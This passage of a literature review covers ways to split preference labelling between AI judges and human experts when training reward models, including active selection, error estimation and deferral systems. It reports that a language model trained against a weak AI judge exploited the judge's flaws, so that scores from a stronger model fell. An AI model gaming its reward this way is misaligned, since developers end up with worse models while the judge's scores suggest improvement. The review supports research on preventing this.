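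Xu and colleagues explain that annotators' mistakes are hard to tell apart from the difficult comparisons that RLTHF selects, so the mistakes would spread through later rounds. They expect annotators to make fewer mistakes when they have fewer comparisons to label, but did not test this. Reversing the labels improved the data, raising DPO's win rate on HH-RLHF from 51.0% with the original human labels to 55.7%. The results show that the selection works when corrections are nearly free of errors, but not how many labels from real annotators it would need.

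A blind spot like the one in the example could also cause errors in this method. If the 200 comparisons share a recognisable feature, the first reward model may learn the judge's mistaken preference. The wrong labels would then have large positive gaps and enter the next training set, and the method could reverse some of the correct ones. As a safeguard, people check a sample from the top of the ranking, amounting to less than 0.1% of the data. Ten checks among the 9,200 confident comparisons would have only a 20% chance of including any from the blind spot.

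### Choosing labels for what they teach

RLTHF asks people about comparisons that the judge probably got wrong. Active reward modelling instead asks about those that would teach the reward model the most. In *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025), the reward is a weighted sum of features from the last layer of a network. Let $d_i$ be the difference between the features of the two answers in comparison $i$, and $p_i$ the current probability that the first answer is better. The information that a set of labels gives about the weights is

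$$\mathcal{I}=\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,d_i d_i^{\top}.$$

The factor $p_i(1-p_i)$ is 0.25 when both answers are equally likely to be better and 0.09 when one has a 90% chance of being better. The best-performing rule, D-optimality, picks the set of comparisons with the largest determinant of $\mathcal{I}$, so it favours uncertain comparisons that differ from each other.

Suppose there are two features and time for two labels. Two even comparisons ($p=0.5$) with $d=(1,0)$ give a determinant of zero, because neither gives any information about the second feature. Replacing one of them with a comparison that has $d=(0,1)$ and $p=0.9$ raises the determinant to $0.25\times0.09=0.0225$. A rule based on uncertainty alone would choose the original pair.

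Shen and colleagues compared eight selection rules on two data sets with three language models. D-optimality and a version of it that takes earlier labels into account did best and were the most stable. Small batches with frequent retraining worked better than large ones. The labels again came from existing reward models, not from people.

This approach accounts for how one label affects others, but it doesn't divide work between a judge and an expert. Comparisons that aren't selected stay unlabelled, and selection doesn't depend on whether the labeller is likely to be right. The approach could also miss the blind spot in the example. If the reward model is as confident as the judge, $p_i(1-p_i)$ is only 0.038, so a comparison would need unusual features to be selected.

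### Using other models to estimate the judge's errors

Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, offer a way to find some confident mistakes. Their task is to train a model on the preferences of many different people. A small language model predicts each person's choice between two answers, and a fixed budget pays for true labels on some of the comparisons. If the small model gives the first answer a probability $\hat p$ of being the person's choice, and three other models give it $\hat\mu$ on average, the estimated error is

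$$s=\hat\mu(1-\hat p)^2+(1-\hat\mu)\hat p^2.$$

At $\hat p=0.96$ and $\hat\mu=0.30$, the score is 0.65, compared with 0.24 when all the models give 0.60. The method therefore requests an expert label for the confident prediction first, while a confidence rule would start with the uncertain one. But if the other models make the same mistake and give 0.90, the score falls to 0.09. This is a real concern because Shi and colleagues found that AI models' errors overlap.

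Ding and colleagues also give extra weight to people whose preferences the labels represent poorly, and to any group the developers want to prioritise. With true labels for 20% of the comparisons, a model trained with DPO recovered 75% to 86% of the improvement that a full set of true labels would bring. Choosing comparisons by the small model's uncertainty recovered 40% to 49%.

The preferences in these training tests were synthetic, and the method treats every expert label as correct. It ranks comparisons by the AI's expected error, which equals the expert's advantage over the AI only if the expert is always right. Developers with access to the other models could also use those models' predictions as labels, which might capture part of the gain without consulting an expert.

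### Outputs that change during training

A deferral system normally does not affect which cases arrive. During reinforcement learning, however, the language model produces the cases, and training rewards it for answers that the judge scores too highly. A mistake that affects 2% of comparisons at the start can become much more common, so a rejector trained on the early outputs may become outdated.

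Ye and Benton (2026) observed this in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* on two tasks: writing short stories and planning experiments for AI safety research. A weak AI judge provided the rewards, and a stronger model took the place of the human expert. The scores the stronger model gave rose at first, then fell within a few hundred training steps as the model being trained exploited the judge's weaknesses. Training with the weak judge alone achieved 8% of the possible improvement on stories and 39% on research plans.

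They then updated the judge several times during training with new written feedback from the expert. This achieved the full improvement on research plans with a tenth of the expert's judgements, and about 80% of the improvement on stories with up to 20 times fewer. Developers who used all 500 expert labels before training would have none left for such updates.

Ye and Benton also tested ways to choose which outputs to send to the expert, using a version of the method that puts feedback in the judge's instructions. Choosing the outputs where the judge's scores varied most, or where it disagreed most with the expert, worked no better than choosing at random. That version needed only five to ten full examples at a time, so the result may not apply to larger numbers of examples.

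*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to ordinary deferral. While the language model trains, a fast reward model compares its answers and passes some uncertain comparisons to a slower AI judge. A comparison can be uncertain because the answers are about equally good, in which case a better judge may not help much, or because it looks unlike the reward model's training data. The method defers only in the second case. This improved the trained model more than sending the same number of random comparisons to the judge, but the expert was again an AI model.

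### When the expert's label is unreliable

Errors in human labels can also be hard to notice. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), annotators failed to notice when researchers swapped their recorded preferences. Reward models learned the resulting errors with no visible change in the usual quality measures. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that many annotations express no real preference. Such comparisons have no true label $y$, so the expert's chance of being right has no clear meaning.

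### Deferral losses and capacity limits in training

*The Differential Reasoning Router* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies learning to defer directly to data labelling at the online retailer Wayfair. To decide whether a photograph can serve as a product's main image, the system chooses between a quick AI answer, a slower one with more reasoning, and a person. It limits the use of reasoning with a learned penalty and human review with fixed thresholds.

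The system was right on 82.8% of test images and sent 21.7% to people, slightly above the 20% limit used to set the thresholds. A simpler rule based on confidence was right on 82.0% and sent 20.0% to people. Both accuracy figures count every human answer as correct. On the images they decided themselves, the two systems were right about 78.0% and 77.5% of the time, so the main benefit was a saving in computation. These figures measure only the labels, which Lyu and colleagues intend for later training.

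*Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) divides a fixed budget between true labels and people's preferences among AI outputs, but does so to estimate statistical quantities, not to train a language model. As of October 2026, no published study appears to use a consistent deferral loss to divide training labels between an AI judge and people with hard limits on their time, and then measure the model trained on those labels.
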